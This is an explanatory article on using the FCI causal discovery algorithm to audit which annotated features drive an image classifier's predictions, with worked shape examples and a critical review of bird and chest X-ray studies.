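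Combining human and automatic annotation may be the best compromise. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts annotate a few images, and a statistical model extends their annotations to images that a vision-language model represents in a similar way. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those from a vision-language model alone, even when experts annotated as little as 1% of the data. Rare features would need more annotation than that, because 1% of 2,000 films is only 20, and a finding present in 3% of films would probably appear on at most one of them.

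### Letting a model propose the features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models*, automated the whole sequence for data that combine images and text. Their system gives pairs of strongly differing samples to a multimodal model, which proposes factors that might explain the differences. The model then merges duplicate factors and annotates every sample, and FCI learns a graph from the resulting table. Where the graph leaves an edge uncertain, the model predicts what else in a sample would change if one factor were changed, and produces the altered text or image. Samples that pass two plausibility checks join the data for the next round.

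Li and colleagues tested this on 200 synthetic descriptions of apples and 60 real lung cancer cases. They used F1 scores, which combine the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items found, and equal 1 for a perfect result. On the apples, the system's average score over four models was 0.89 for the factors but 0.57 for the edges, and it missed about half of the true edges. COAT, an earlier method, scored 0.53 for the factors and 0.29 for the edges. The four models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now old, and newer ones may annotate better.

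The proposed factors look useful for an audit, but the imagined samples do not. With Gemini 2.0, leaving out the samples lowered the edge score on the lung cancer cases from 0.87 to 0.38, so much of the graph came from what the model had already learned about lung cancer. That may be acceptable when the aim is to find what causes a disease, as it was here. An auditor wants to know whether a classifier departs from medical knowledge, and samples generated from that knowledge would tend to hide any departure. The auditor also doesn't need a language model to predict the outcome, since the classifier itself can be run on the altered input.

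### Background knowledge and its cost

The auditor can also constrain the graph with facts that the data don't contain. Sani and colleagues impose only one constraint, that the prediction causes no feature, but they mention several others.

| Assumption | What it contributes | Possible cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction causes no feature | An arrowhead at the prediction on every edge that reaches it | A feature that the prediction influenced looks like a driver or a bystander |
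| Some variables come before others, as the hospital comes before the findings | An arrowhead at the later variable | A bystander may look like a driver |
| No feature causes another | Double-headed edges between features | The graph omits effects that pass through other features |
| No hidden variable confounds a particular pair | A tail in place of a circle mark | A bystander may look like a driver |

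Without such assumptions, the graph may contain little except circle marks. Sani and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of the analysis, since it shows that the features and assumptions aren't sufficient to identify the causes of the output. But such a graph tempts auditors to assume more than they know.

Some wrong assumptions conflict with the data. If the auditor of the shapes classifier assumed that nothing hidden affects both the triangle and the output, that would rule out an edge between them with arrowheads at both ends. No other edge would fit, because the data require an arrowhead at the triangle and the auditor's knowledge requires one at the output.

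Other wrong assumptions can't be detected from the data. In the earlier example of the heart and the fluid, the verdict that fluid drives the prediction depends on the assumption that fluid doesn't enlarge the heart, and no amount of data on the same variables would reveal whether that assumption is wrong. The auditor can at least relearn the graph, leaving out one assumption at a time, and report which verdicts depend on each.

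## Learning the graph with the FCI algorithm

Once the table of features and predictions is ready, the auditor can run *FCI* (Fast Causal Inference), the algorithm that Sani and colleagues used. FCI tests which variables are independent, given which others, then determines which edges and marks those results require. It outputs a PAG, in which a circle at one end of an edge means that the test results don't determine the mark there. With only a few features, one can do the whole calculation by hand.

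### Removing edges

FCI begins by joining every pair of variables with an edge that has a circle mark at both ends (o–o). For each pair, it then looks for a *separating set*, a set of other recorded variables that makes the pair independent when held fixed. It tries the empty set first, then single variables, then sets of two, and so on. It draws the candidates from the *neighbours* of either variable, the variables that still share an edge with it. As soon as it finds a separating set, it deletes the edge and stores the set, which it later uses to mark the remaining edges.

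Each decision depends on a statistical test, usually the chi-square test for yes-or-no features. This test measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if the variables were independent. The algorithm keeps the edge if a departure that large would be rare among independent variables. Sani and colleagues set the threshold for "rare" at a probability of 0.005 in their shapes example.

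### The extra search for hidden variables

If no variables are hidden, searching among the neighbours of a pair of variables is enough to find a separating set. Otherwise, the set may have to include a variable that isn't a neighbour of either one.

Suppose an X-ray classifier responds to the metal token and to signs of severe illness, but ignores the height of the patient's shoulders. The auditor records the hospital, the token, the patient's posture (lying or standing), the shoulder height and the prediction, but not the severity of the illness or which technician took the X-ray. The hospital influences the token and the posture, and the posture influences the shoulder height. Sicker patients are more likely to lie down. The technicians rotate between the hospitals, and each has their own way of placing the token and positioning the shoulders.

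Shoulder height and the prediction then have the same two neighbours, the token and the posture. The pair stays associated whether the auditor fixes neither, one or both of them. The token is a common effect of the hospital and the technician, and the posture is a common effect of the hospital and the illness, so fixing both connects the technician to the illness through the hospital. The pair becomes independent only if the auditor also fixes the hospital, which is not a neighbour of either variable. A search that fixes only neighbours would therefore leave a false edge between shoulder height and the prediction.

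FCI deals with this by searching a second time. It provisionally marks the colliders it can identify. For each variable, it then collects every other variable connected to that one by a path on which each intermediate variable is either a collider or has two neighbours on the path that share an edge. It retests the remaining edges with separating sets drawn from this larger pool. In the example, the token is a collider between shoulder height and the hospital, so the hospital enters the pool and FCI deletes the false edge. FCI then erases the provisional marks and marks the edges afresh.

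### Rules for marking the ends

*A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) gives eleven rules, R0 to R10, for replacing circle marks. The shapes need only R0 and R1, but R2 and R8 are also likely to come up in an audit. In the table below, a question mark stands for any mark.

| Rule | If the graph contains | Then mark | Because |
|---|---|---|---|
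| R0 | A, B and C, with edges A–B and B–C but none between A and C, and B is not in the set that separated A from C | A ?→ B ←? C | If B were a cause of A or C, A and C would be associated until one fixed B |
| R1 | A ?→ B o–? C, with no edge between A and C, and R0 did not apply | B → C | A second arrowhead at B would make B a collider, which R0 has ruled out |
| R2 | A → B ?→ C or A ?→ B → C, and A ?–o C | A ?→ C | If C caused A, the graph would contain a loop or contradict an arrowhead |
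| R8 | A → B → C and A o→ C | A → C | A already causes C through B |

R3 adds further arrowheads, and R9 and R10 find further tails. R0 cannot handle colliders whose two neighbours share an edge. R4 handles some of these by using a longer path that ends at a variable with no edge to the path's starting point. R5, R6 and R7 matter only if selection may have affected the sample, so Sani and colleagues, who do not consider selection, do not need them. FCI applies the rules repeatedly until none of them changes the graph.

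The original algorithm had only rules R0 to R4. As Hahn and colleagues explain, these find every arrowhead that the independences determine but not every tail, and the later rules supply the missing tails. In an audit, the original version could therefore identify features that merely accompany the predictions, but it might leave a circle mark on a cause even when the independences determined a tail there.

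The auditor adds one constraint, that the prediction causes no feature. This puts an arrowhead at the prediction on every remaining edge that touches it. Sani and colleagues describe the constraint this way in their main text, but in an appendix they require the prediction to be a descendant, or effect, of the features. That much stronger assumption would make every feature a driver in advance and would exclude the double-headed edge they report, so the main text's description is presumably the right one.

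### The shapes without horizontal bars

In the shapes example, the classifier outputs 1 when an image contains both a vertical and a horizontal bar. The auditor has recorded circles (C), triangles (T), vertical bars (V) and the output (Ŷ), but not horizontal bars. The percentages below come from the probabilities that generate the images, so they show what FCI would find with unlimited data. Where two percentages appear, the first is for images that contain the first shape named in the row. The third column gives an example of the association that remains after conditioning on other variables.

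| Pair | All images | With other variables fixed | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and V | Vertical bar in 45%, 45% | Not needed | Deleted |
| C and Ŷ | Output 1 for 36%, 36% | Not needed | Deleted |
| C and T | Triangle in 53%, 30% | Vertical bar, output 0: 33%, 12% | Kept |
| V and T | Triangle in 53%, 22% | Output 0: 17%, 22% | Kept |
| V and Ŷ | Output 1 for 80%, 0% | Circle, no triangle: 52%, 0% | Kept |
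| T and Ŷ | Output 1 for 62%, 22% | Vertical bar, no circle: 95%, 67% | Kept |

FCI needs 18 different tests to establish this. The empty set separates the circle from the vertical bar and from the output, so those two pairs take one test each. The other four pairs take four tests each, because the algorithm must try fixing neither, either or both of the remaining variables. The extra search accounts for two of the 18 tests and deletes no edges.

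Four edges remain, all with circle marks at both ends. FCI marks them as follows:

1. The circle and the vertical bar both have an edge to the triangle but none to each other, and the set that separated them is empty. R0 puts arrowheads at the triangle, which gives C o→ T and V o→ T.
2. The circle and the output also both have an edge to the triangle but none to each other, and the set that separated them is empty as well. R0 puts an arrowhead at the triangle on its edge to the output.
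3. The constraint puts arrowheads at the output on both of its edges, which gives T ↔ Ŷ and V o→ Ŷ.

None of the other rules applies. The result agrees with the graph that Sani and colleagues learned from simulated images.

The least reliable edge in this calculation is the one between the vertical bar and the triangle. Among images with an output of 0, triangles are slightly less common when there is a vertical bar, because a vertical bar with an output of 0 implies that there is no horizontal bar. At the threshold of 0.005, the test for this association would miss it in about nine of ten samples of 2,000 images but detect it in about nine of ten samples of 20,000. If the test missed it, FCI would delete the edge but still reach the same conclusion about the triangle, because that conclusion depends on the circle.

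### Why the triangle is a bystander

Step 2 is decisive. Circles make triangles more likely, since a triangle appears in 53% of images with a circle and 30% of those without. If triangles raised the chance of a positive output, circles would indirectly raise it too.

Suppose the whole association between triangles and the output were causal, so that a triangle raised the chance of a positive output from 22% to 62%. The output would then be 1 for about 43% of images with a circle and 34% of those without, a gap of roughly 10 points. The actual figure is 36% for both, so an effect of the triangle can't explain the association. The output doesn't cause triangles either, which leaves only a hidden common cause.

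This argument could fail if circles also lowered the chance of a positive output by exactly 10 points through another route, because the two effects would then cancel out. FCI assumes faithfulness, which rules out such exact cancellations.

FCI can also miss a small effect in a finite sample. If only a tenth of the triangle's association with the output were causal, the circle would shift the output by about one point. Even with 20,000 images, the test would usually miss this shift, and FCI would still report T ↔ Ŷ. An auditor can therefore rule out a large effect of the triangle more confidently than a small one. The test would be more sensitive if it used a variable more strongly linked to the triangle than the circle is.

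### A classifier that reads only triangles

Suppose someone runs another classifier on the same images. It outputs 1 if it detects a triangle, but on a random 10% of images it gives the opposite answer. The auditor records the same four variables as before.

The output is now associated with all three shapes. It is 1 for 53% of images with a circle and 34% of those without, and for 52% of images with a vertical bar and 27% of those without. But once the auditor holds the triangle fixed, the circle and the vertical bar make no difference. The output is 1 for 90% of images with a triangle and 10% of those without.

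FCI therefore deletes three edges. The empty set separates the circle from the vertical bar, as before, and the triangle separates each of them from the output. R0 again gives C o→ T and V o→ T. It doesn't apply to the circle, the triangle and the output this time, because the triangle is in the set that separated the other two. R1 instead orients the remaining edge as T → Ŷ, because the circle's edge has an arrowhead at the triangle, the circle has no edge to the output, and the triangle isn't a collider between them.

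| Output is 1, with and without a circle | Classifier that needs both bars | Classifier that reads triangles |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 36%, 36% | 53%, 34% |
| Images with a triangle | 55%, 67% | 90%, 90% |
| Images without a triangle | 14%, 23% | 10%, 10% |
| Vertical bar's edge to the output | V o→ Ŷ | None |
| Triangle's edge to the output | T ↔ Ŷ | T → Ŷ |

The triangle is strongly associated with the output of both classifiers. When the auditor fixes the triangle, the circle becomes associated with the first classifier's output, which it was independent of before, and loses its association with the second's.

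The auditor didn't need the constraint on the prediction for the second classifier, because the independences alone determine both ends of the edge. The arrow is also visible in Zhang's sense, which rules out a hidden confounder of the two variables it connects.

The random mistakes are necessary here. Without them, the output would be a copy of the triangle column, and FCI could delete edges that belong in the graph, as with the scanner and its grain.

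### Evidence for an arrowhead and for a tail

In both runs, the mark at the triangle depended on a third variable. More generally, to find out whether a feature Z causes the prediction, the auditor needs a helper variable W with an edge to Z.

| How W relates to the prediction | Mark at Z on its edge to the prediction |
|---|---|
| Independent under conditions that do not include fixing Z | Arrowhead, so Z is not a cause |
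| Independent only if one fixes Z, and the edge between W and Z has an arrowhead at Z | Tail, so Z is a cause |
| Independent only if one fixes Z, but the mark at Z on the edge from W is unknown | Circle mark |
| Associated whatever one fixes | Circle mark, unless another variable or rule settles it |

A tail therefore takes more evidence than an arrowhead, because the auditor must already know that Z doesn't cause W. In the second run, the auditor learned this from the vertical bar, whose independence from the circle put the arrowheads at the triangle. If the auditor had recorded only the circle, the triangle and the output, the arrowhead would have had to come from background knowledge, as it did for the heart and the fluid.

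*Score matching through the roof* (2024) notes that FCI's orientation rules all depend on colliders, so the algorithm can't orient any edge if the data contain none. An auditor whose recorded features are all strongly associated with one another may therefore get little from FCI except the arrowheads that the constraint provides.

The vertical bar keeps its circle mark in the first run because it has no suitable helper. The circle shape has no edge to the vertical bar, and the triangle has an edge to the output. Recording a random cause of vertical bars would not be enough to remove the mark in this case. Suppose a fault in the drawing program forces a vertical bar into some randomly chosen images before the program decides whether to add a horizontal one, and the auditor knows which images were affected. Among images with a vertical bar, the output would be 1 for 72% of those with the fault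 and 80% of those without it. The rates differ because an ordinary vertical bar is evidence that the label is 1, which makes a horizontal bar more likely, whereas a forced one is not. The fault would therefore have its own edge to the output, and the circle mark would stay.

If the auditor also recorded the true label, they could show that the vertical bar is a driver without recording the horizontal bar. With the vertical bar and the label both fixed, the fault makes no difference to the output. The fault and the label are also independent, so R0 puts arrowheads at the vertical bar, and R1 then gives V → Ŷ.

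### What FCI guarantees

If every independence test gives the right answer, FCI is *sound*, meaning that every arrowhead and tail in its output is correct. Zhang proved that it is also complete. According to Colombo and colleagues, Spirtes and colleagues first proved soundness for any number of hidden variables and later extended the proof to selection.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

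- *The Markov condition.* In the full causal graph, including the hidden variables, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes.
- *Faithfulness.* The data contain no independences beyond those that follow from the graph.
- *No loops.* No variable causes itself by way of others.
- *Independent rows.* Each row of the table is a separate draw from the same population.
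- *No selection.* The recorded variables didn't influence which cases entered the sample. FCI can do without this assumption, but the marks then have the weaker meanings described earlier.

With real data, the guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit. *The Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI) Algorithm for Continuous Variables* (2016), a guide from the Center for Causal Discovery (CCD), describes FCI as inaccurate on samples of realistic size, both in which edges it keeps and in how it marks them. The guide is concerned with much larger problems than the one with four shapes, but a single wrong test result can cause errors in a small problem too.

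### Adding background knowledge

Completeness is harder to guarantee once the auditor adds facts that aren't in the data, because a new arrowhead can imply others that the standard rules may not find.

Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, studied background knowledge that comes in *tiers*, where variables in a later tier can't cause variables in an earlier one. They proved that FCI remains sound if the tiers are correct, so the marks it adds can be trusted. But it may not be complete, so it might leave some circle marks that the data and the tiers together would determine. Researchers have proved completeness for certain kinds of background knowledge, but whether it holds for tiers in general is still open.

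The constraint that a prediction causes no feature is a simple case of tiers, with the features in the first and the prediction in the second. It also seems to count as "local" knowledge, which concerns the marks around particular variables, because it fixes the mark at the prediction on every edge that reaches it. Wang and colleagues gave rules for local knowledge that are proven complete. An auditor who also puts the hospital before the findings, or imposes an order on the findings themselves, may be using knowledge for which no rules have been proven complete. The resulting graph could then be less informative than it should be, but it would not be false as long as the order is right.

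For the shapes, all eight ways of filling in the circle marks fit the data, so no further rule could have determined any of them.

Bang and Didelez also show that tiers can reduce the number of tests. If two variables can be separated, they can be separated without using any variable from a tier later than both of them. A separating set for two features therefore never has to include the prediction. In the shapes example, this removes four of the 18 tests, including the fragile one that compared vertical bars and triangles among images with an output of 0. Bang and Didelez prove that the algorithm remains sound and complete when tiers are used only in this way. In small samples, the restriction also removes some opportunities for error.

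### Variants of the algorithm

FCI becomes slow when there are many variables, and its tests become unreliable when they condition on many variables at once. Several variants address one or both problems.

| Method | What it changes | What the auditor gains | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime FCI | Limits how many variables a test may fix | Speed, and fewer tests on tiny groups | Some marks stay undecided |
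| RFCI | Replaces the extra search with a few smaller tests | Much more speed on large graphs | An edge may remain between variables that some set would separate |
| GFCI | Starts from a graph chosen by its overall fit to the data | Better accuracy in simulations | Some speed |
| FoundCause | Uses a neural network trained on artificial data | An answer in seconds, with separate probabilities for causation and confounding | FCI's guarantee |

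Colombo and colleagues introduced RFCI (Really Fast Causal Inference) and proved that the causal information in its output is correct in the limit of large samples. In their simulations, it made about as many errors as FCI and was the only feasible option on large graphs. Most audits involve a few dozen features at most, so they have less to gain from RFCI's speed. They may gain more from Anytime FCI's cap on how many features a test can hold fixed, because tests that fix five or six at once soon have too few images to work with.

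GFCI (Greedy Fast Causal Inference) combines tests with a *score*, which increases with how well a graph fits the data and decreases with its number of edges. It first searches for the graph with the best score, assuming there are no hidden confounders. It then uses FCI's tests to delete more edges, keeps some of the orientations from the first search, and applies FCI's rules. This has an advantage over FCI because the score takes all the data into account together, whereas FCI acts on one test at a time.

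The CCD guide reports simulations by Ogarrio and colleagues with 1,000 continuous variables, in which GFCI was more accurate overall than RFCI and another variant, FCI+. With 50 hidden variables, 1,000 edges and 200 samples, 96% of GFCI's arrowheads were correct, compared with 37% of RFCI's. Double-headed edges were much harder to find. Across the eight settings, GFCI found at most 33% of the true ones, and only 1% or 2% with 200 samples, though between 50% and 85% of those it reported were correct. At most 16% of the double-headed edges that RFCI reported were correct.

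These figures are discouraging because an auditor relies on double-headed edges to identify bystanders. An audit is probably easier than the figures imply, since it has far fewer variables and one end of every edge touching the prediction is known in advance. The figures still suggest that failing to find a double-headed edge is weak evidence that no feature is a bystander.

A newer approach, *amortised* causal discovery, trains a neural network on many artificial datasets whose causal graphs are known, so that it can estimate the graph of a new dataset without a search. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applies this approach to hidden confounders. For each pair of variables, its model gives one probability that the first causes the second and another that the two share a hidden common cause. The model can therefore report both at once, which a MAG can't do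 because it has at most one edge between two variables. Its arrows also have a narrower meaning, since the model is meant to report an arrow only if the first variable affects the second by a route that avoids the other recorded variables.

On 14 real and partly real datasets, FoundCause had the best averages among 19 methods. Its lead was narrow in edge F1 score (0.531 against 0.516 for the next best) and clearer in the number of edge corrections needed per variable (0.875 against 0.956). With an F1 score near 0.5, it still gets many edges wrong.

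The limits on what can be learned from data still apply to FoundCause, as Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge. According to the CCD guide, when variables are categories, no algorithm can distinguish between the causal graphs that a PAG covers unless it makes further assumptions. If FoundCause gave a 90% probability that the vertical bar in the shapes drives the output, for example, that figure would have to come from the artificial datasets it was trained on. It might be a reasonable guess, but FCI's circle mark shows more plainly that the question can't be answered from the records. For an audit, FoundCause seems most useful for choosing which features to test first by editing the input.

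### Software

Sani and colleagues ran FCI in Tetrad, a free program. FCI is also available in the R package pcalg, which includes RFCI, and in the Python package causal-learn. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, reports that both packages accept prior knowledge, so an auditor can impose the constraint on the prediction in either. An auditor should also check the output to confirm that every edge touching the prediction has an arrowhead at that end.

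The settings can also affect the result. One option decides whether a variable is a collider by majority vote over all the separating sets the tests find, instead of using only the first, which makes a single wrong test less harmful. However, *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) gives an example in which FCI with this option misses two arrowheads that the standard version finds, so the option makes the algorithm incomplete. In the shapes example, the vote on the triangle would be unanimous, because the circle and the output are independent both overall and with the vertical bar fixed, and neither separating set contains the triangle.

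## Results on a bird classifier and a chest X-ray classifier

FCI gave the right answer for the shapes, but the researchers had built that classifier themselves and knew what it responded to. Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two networks whose drivers nobody knew. One sorts photographs of birds into groups, and the other screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. Their paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Versions dated September 2023 and January 2025 both describe the two studies but differ on which features drive the bird network.

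### Nine groups of birds

The photographs came from a public collection of 11,788 images of 200 bird species. Many species have few images, so Sani and colleagues combined 93 of them into nine groups (flycatchers, gulls, kingfishers, sparrows, terns, vireos, warblers, woodpeckers and wrens) and excluded the rest. They discarded images from the larger groups until all nine were roughly equal in size, which left 3,538 images. They used 2,489 of these to train ResNet18, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs. It put 86.57% of 529 test images in the right group, compared with about 11% for guessing.

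Each image in the collection comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are rounded. The researchers merged these into 26 features with between four and seven values each, including a value for "missing". Sixteen of the 26 describe the colour of some part of the bird, five describe patterns, and the others are size, bill length and the shapes of the bill, wings and tail.

They then drew 50 bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by picking images from the original at random and allowing repeats, and ran FCI on each. They used the chi-square test, held at most four features fixed at once, and assumed that the prediction causes no feature. They measured each feature's *edge stability* as the share of the 50 graphs that had either a directed edge (→) or an edge with a circle mark (o→) from the feature to the prediction.

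In the January 2025 version, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape have the most stable edges. The researchers conclude that wing shape and wing pattern are important to the network but wing colour is not, and that tail shape may matter but tail pattern does not. They show the stabilities only in a chart, with no percentages in the text and no stated threshold for counting an edge as stable.

The measure discards much of the information in the graph. A feature with a directed edge in all 50 graphs scores 100%, but so does one with a circle mark in all 50, even though a circle mark means that the feature may have no effect. A score of zero could mean that the feature never had an edge to the prediction or that it always had a double-headed one. Only the double-headed edge would show that the feature is a bystander and that some driver is missing from the list. FCI's main achievement in the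 shapes example was to identify the triangle as a bystander, but neither version names a bird feature or an X-ray finding that FCI identified in this way.

The conclusion about wing colour is also doubtful because the researchers put grey, black, brown and reddish brown into a single category. If the network told gulls from wrens partly by whether their wings were grey or brown, the wing-colour column wouldn't record that difference. The colours of the wings, back and upperparts also overlap a great deal, so each may seem to add nothing once FCI holds the others fixed. The network could therefore depend heavily on the colour of the upper body without any one of these features having a stable edge.

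A stable edge is also hard to interpret. Suppose annotators left wing shape blank when they couldn't see the wings clearly. The value "missing" would then partly record the bird's pose, which is likely to correlate with the background, since a bird in flight often has sky behind it. A network that responded to the sky and not to wing shape could still produce an edge linking wing shape to the prediction. Background isn't among the 26 features, so it could influence the graph only as a hidden confounder.

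Even after the merging, some tests had very little data. Testing a five-valued feature against the nine possible predictions, with four other five-valued features held fixed, takes a table of 28,125 cells, and there were only 3,538 images to fill them.

### What changed between versions

| | September 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test threshold for birds | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| Most stable bird features | Size, eye colour, bill shape | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape |
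| Bird images for training | 2,849 | 2,489 |
| Test threshold for X-rays | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| X-rays in the study | 239 | 240 |
| X-rays reserved for testing | 50 | 55 |
| Most stable X-ray findings | Atelectasis, infiltration, effusion | Atelectasis, infiltration, effusion |

The number of training images in the earlier version is probably a misprint, because only 2,489 agrees with the total of 3,538. The bird network's accuracy is the same in both versions, so the researchers may well have used the same network. If so, the new threshold is the most obvious explanation for the new list of features, but neither version discusses the difference.

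At a threshold of 0.00001, FCI keeps an edge only if the evidence of an association is very strong. One might therefore expect the remaining edges to be a subset of those kept at 0.05, with size, eye colour and bill shape still near the top.

Relaxing the threshold could have pushed them down the ranking in at least two ways. With more edges left in the graph, each feature has more neighbours, so FCI has more sets of features to hold fixed when it tests for independence. One of the extra tests may find an independence, rightly or wrongly, and FCI would then delete an edge that it had kept under the stricter threshold. The extra edges can also change the arrowheads. If the edge from size to the prediction became double-headed, it would no longer count towards the stability of size, even though it was still in the graph.

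The September 2023 version also contradicts itself. In their results, Sani and colleagues name size, eye colour and bill shape as the most stable causes. But their graph from one of the runs, which shows every feature that had an edge to the prediction, includes none of the three. It shows throat colour, underparts colour, upper tail colour, wing shape and wing pattern, and the caption calls the last two the most stable causes. The comparison with heat maps also treats the wing features as the important ones. Some of the text and figures probably came from a run with different settings. The January 2025 version removes the conflict by naming the wing features throughout.

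Both versions describe their three bird features as "intuitively salient" for telling birds apart. The description is fair in both cases, since birds differ in size and bill shape as well as in their wings. But almost any three of the 26 features could be described that way, so a result's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct.

High edge stability wouldn't have revealed this either. All 50 runs used the same threshold, so the share of runs in which an edge appears measures how much the result depends on the particular images, not on the threshold. Until someone reports the stabilities at several thresholds, neither list of bird features deserves much confidence.

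### Seven findings on chest X-rays

For the second study, Sani and colleagues used their 120 pneumonia films and 120 randomly chosen controls with "no findings". They recorded seven findings, each coded 1 if the radiologist's report contained it and 0 otherwise:

- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart
- atelectasis, lung tissue that has partly collapsed
- effusion, fluid around the lung
- infiltration, a hazy or dense area in the lung tissue
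- a mass
- a nodule
- pneumothorax, air around the lung that makes it collapse

The researchers used the same kind of network as for the birds, and it classified 74.55% of the test films correctly. The September 2023 version gives the number of test films as 50, which can't be right, because accuracy on 50 films must be a multiple of 2%. The January 2025 version gives 55, and 41 correct out of 55 is 74.55%. With so few test films, the network's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 62% to 84%.

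The earlier version also has one fewer film because the researchers excluded a control with missing information. They don't explain why the later version includes all 240.

They ran FCI on 100 bootstrap samples, this time without limiting how many findings a test could hold fixed. Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion had the most stable edges to the prediction. These edges were directed in some samples and had circle marks in others. Masses and nodules did not appear important. The researchers call the result reassuring because the three findings are clinically relevant in patients with pneumonia.

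The same three findings ranked highest in both versions, although the test threshold changed from 0.05 to 0.01. This result looks more robust than the bird result, but the way the researchers chose the controls could have produced it even if the network responded to none of the seven findings.

### Controls with no findings

Every control has a zero in all seven columns, so each finding will accompany positive predictions even if the network does not use it. How easily this could cause errors in FCI's output depends on how common the finding is.

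Suppose the network ignores all seven findings and responds to something else that differs between the two groups of films. A finding will still pass FCI's test for association with the prediction if it appears on enough of the 120 pneumonia films. The table shows how many films are needed in a typical sample, for a network that classifies about three-quarters of each group correctly and for one that has memorised every label.

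| Test threshold | Network right about 75% of each group | Network that reproduces every label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 of 120 | 4 of 120 |
| 0.01 | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 |

The last column matters because the graph may include the 185 films outside the test set, whose labels the network could have memorised.

Holding the other findings fixed doesn't solve the problem. Among films with none of the other six findings, those that show effusion are all pneumonia films, while those without effusion include all 120 controls. The network will therefore still predict pneumonia more often for the films with effusion. The findings also remain associated with one another, because they appear only on the pneumonia films. With unlimited data, FCI would find no independences, so it would join every pair of variables and couldn't determine any mark at a finding's end. All seven edges to the prediction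 would then become Z o→ Ŷ under the assumption that the prediction causes no finding.

If a network ignored all seven findings, each would still count as a perfectly stable possible cause of its predictions under the researchers' measure.

With only 240 films, whether a finding keeps its edges would depend largely on how common it is. Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion may appear on more of the pneumonia films than masses and nodules do. Sani and colleagues don't report how many films showed each finding, so readers can't tell a finding that doesn't affect the network's predictions from one that is rare.

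The directed edges in some of the samples don't establish that the network used those findings. All seven findings influenced which films entered the study, as in the invented archive of films with fluid or nodules, so a directed edge from any of them could be correct even if the network ignored it. Some of the directed edges may also be errors, because FCI must find an independence before it can mark a tail, and rare findings can look independent in a small sample.

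Resampling can't expose the problem because every bootstrap sample draws its controls from the same 120 films. An association created by the study's design will recur across samples, so its edge will look stable.

None of this shows that the network ignores the three findings. Pneumonia often appears on a film as a hazy area, so a network that detects pneumonia in three films out of four may well respond to infiltration. But doctors already knew that infiltration accompanies pneumonia, and the graph adds very little evidence about the network.

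A better analysis could have compared only the 120 pneumonia films with each other, because none of the controls has any findings and so they can't show how the network responds to findings. If the network missed 30 of the 120, for example, the analysis could test whether those 30 showed fewer infiltrations than the other 90. That is a small sample, and it would be smaller still if most of the films came from the training set. Drawing new controls from all films without pneumonia would help more, since the full collection should include many that show an effusion or a nodule.

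### Comparison with heat maps

Sani and colleagues also applied two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to both networks. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around that image, and colours each patch by whether the patch counts for or against the predicted class. SHAP estimates Shapley values for the parts of the input. It produced a separate map for each class, giving nine maps for a bird photograph and two for an X-ray.

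The researchers used the default settings of both programs and showed the results for a few images. On the bird photographs, the maps mostly highlight the bird, and on the X-rays they highlight large parts of the lungs. Like other saliency maps, they can't separate features that share the same pixels, such as an effusion and a pneumothorax in the same part of the chest. Each map also describes a single image, so a handful of them can't show what causes the predictions in general.

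These criticisms are fair, but FCI can distinguish wing shape from wing pattern only because annotators had already recorded them separately, and LIME and SHAP received no such information. The comparison therefore shows that named features make an explanation easier to understand, but not that they make it more accurate, because nobody knew what actually caused either network's predictions.

Heat maps also have an advantage that the comparison leaves out. If the pneumonia network responded to a metal token in the corner of the film, a heat map might highlight that corner. The graph couldn't reveal this, because the token isn't one of the seven findings. Neither are chest drains or scanner type, although earlier studies had given good reason to suspect all three.

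FCI needs only the network's predictions and the annotations, whereas LIME has to run the network again on altered copies of each image. Sani and colleagues point out that an auditor could therefore use FCI to study a proprietary classifier without access to it.

### How one could test the verdicts

Neither version reports a test of the verdicts on the real networks. Only the shapes had known answers, and for the real networks the researchers rely on how stable the edges are and whether the features make sense. Li and colleagues' later system also runs FCI on annotated features, but its lung cancer results are about the causes of the disease, not the causes of a classifier's predictions.

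The bird network is right about most images, and perhaps nearly all of the 2,489 it trained on, so a graph of its predictions may mainly show how gulls differ from wrens. A simple first test would be to relearn the graph with the true label in place of the prediction. If wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape had edges to the true label as stable as their edges to the prediction, the network might still use them, but the graph would add no evidence of this beyond the network's accuracy.

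A more informative test would run the method on a network that can't use a certain feature. One could cover the wings with a plain rectangle in every photograph, train a new network on the covered images and keep the annotations from the originals. Wing pattern would still be associated with the predictions, because birds in the same group tend to have similar wings, but it could no longer affect them. A directed edge from wing pattern to the prediction would then be a mistake. An edge with a circle mark wouldn't strictly be a mistake, but it would still count towards edge stability. The experiment would show how high a feature can score without affecting the predictions, which would help to interpret the scores of the original features.

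The most direct test is to change a feature in the image and run the original network again. Sani and colleagues describe two cases of this with other classifiers. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial network on the same photographs of skin lesions with and without violet markings, and found that the markings significantly affected how likely the network was to classify a lesion as cancerous.

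The other case involved Google's Vision Cloud, a service that labels photographs. It labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", and a similar picture with a light-skinned person "electronic device". The two pictures may have differed in other ways, but when someone crudely recoloured the dark skin in the first picture to light beige, the label changed to "monocular". Google apologised and revised the service, but denied there was evidence of systematic bias related to skin colour. One altered photograph can't show how often skin colour changes the label, and the crude recolouring itself may have affected the output. Still, it is more direct evidence than the bird or X-ray study provides, because someone changed the image and saw the label change.

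## How the graph goes wrong and how to check it

A wrong graph looks just like a right one. Some wrong graphs conflict with the data they came from, and an auditor can discover this by testing the data again. Others fit the data perfectly but are wrong because the annotations contain mistakes or because someone selected which cases to include. To detect these errors, the auditor needs information that isn't in the data.

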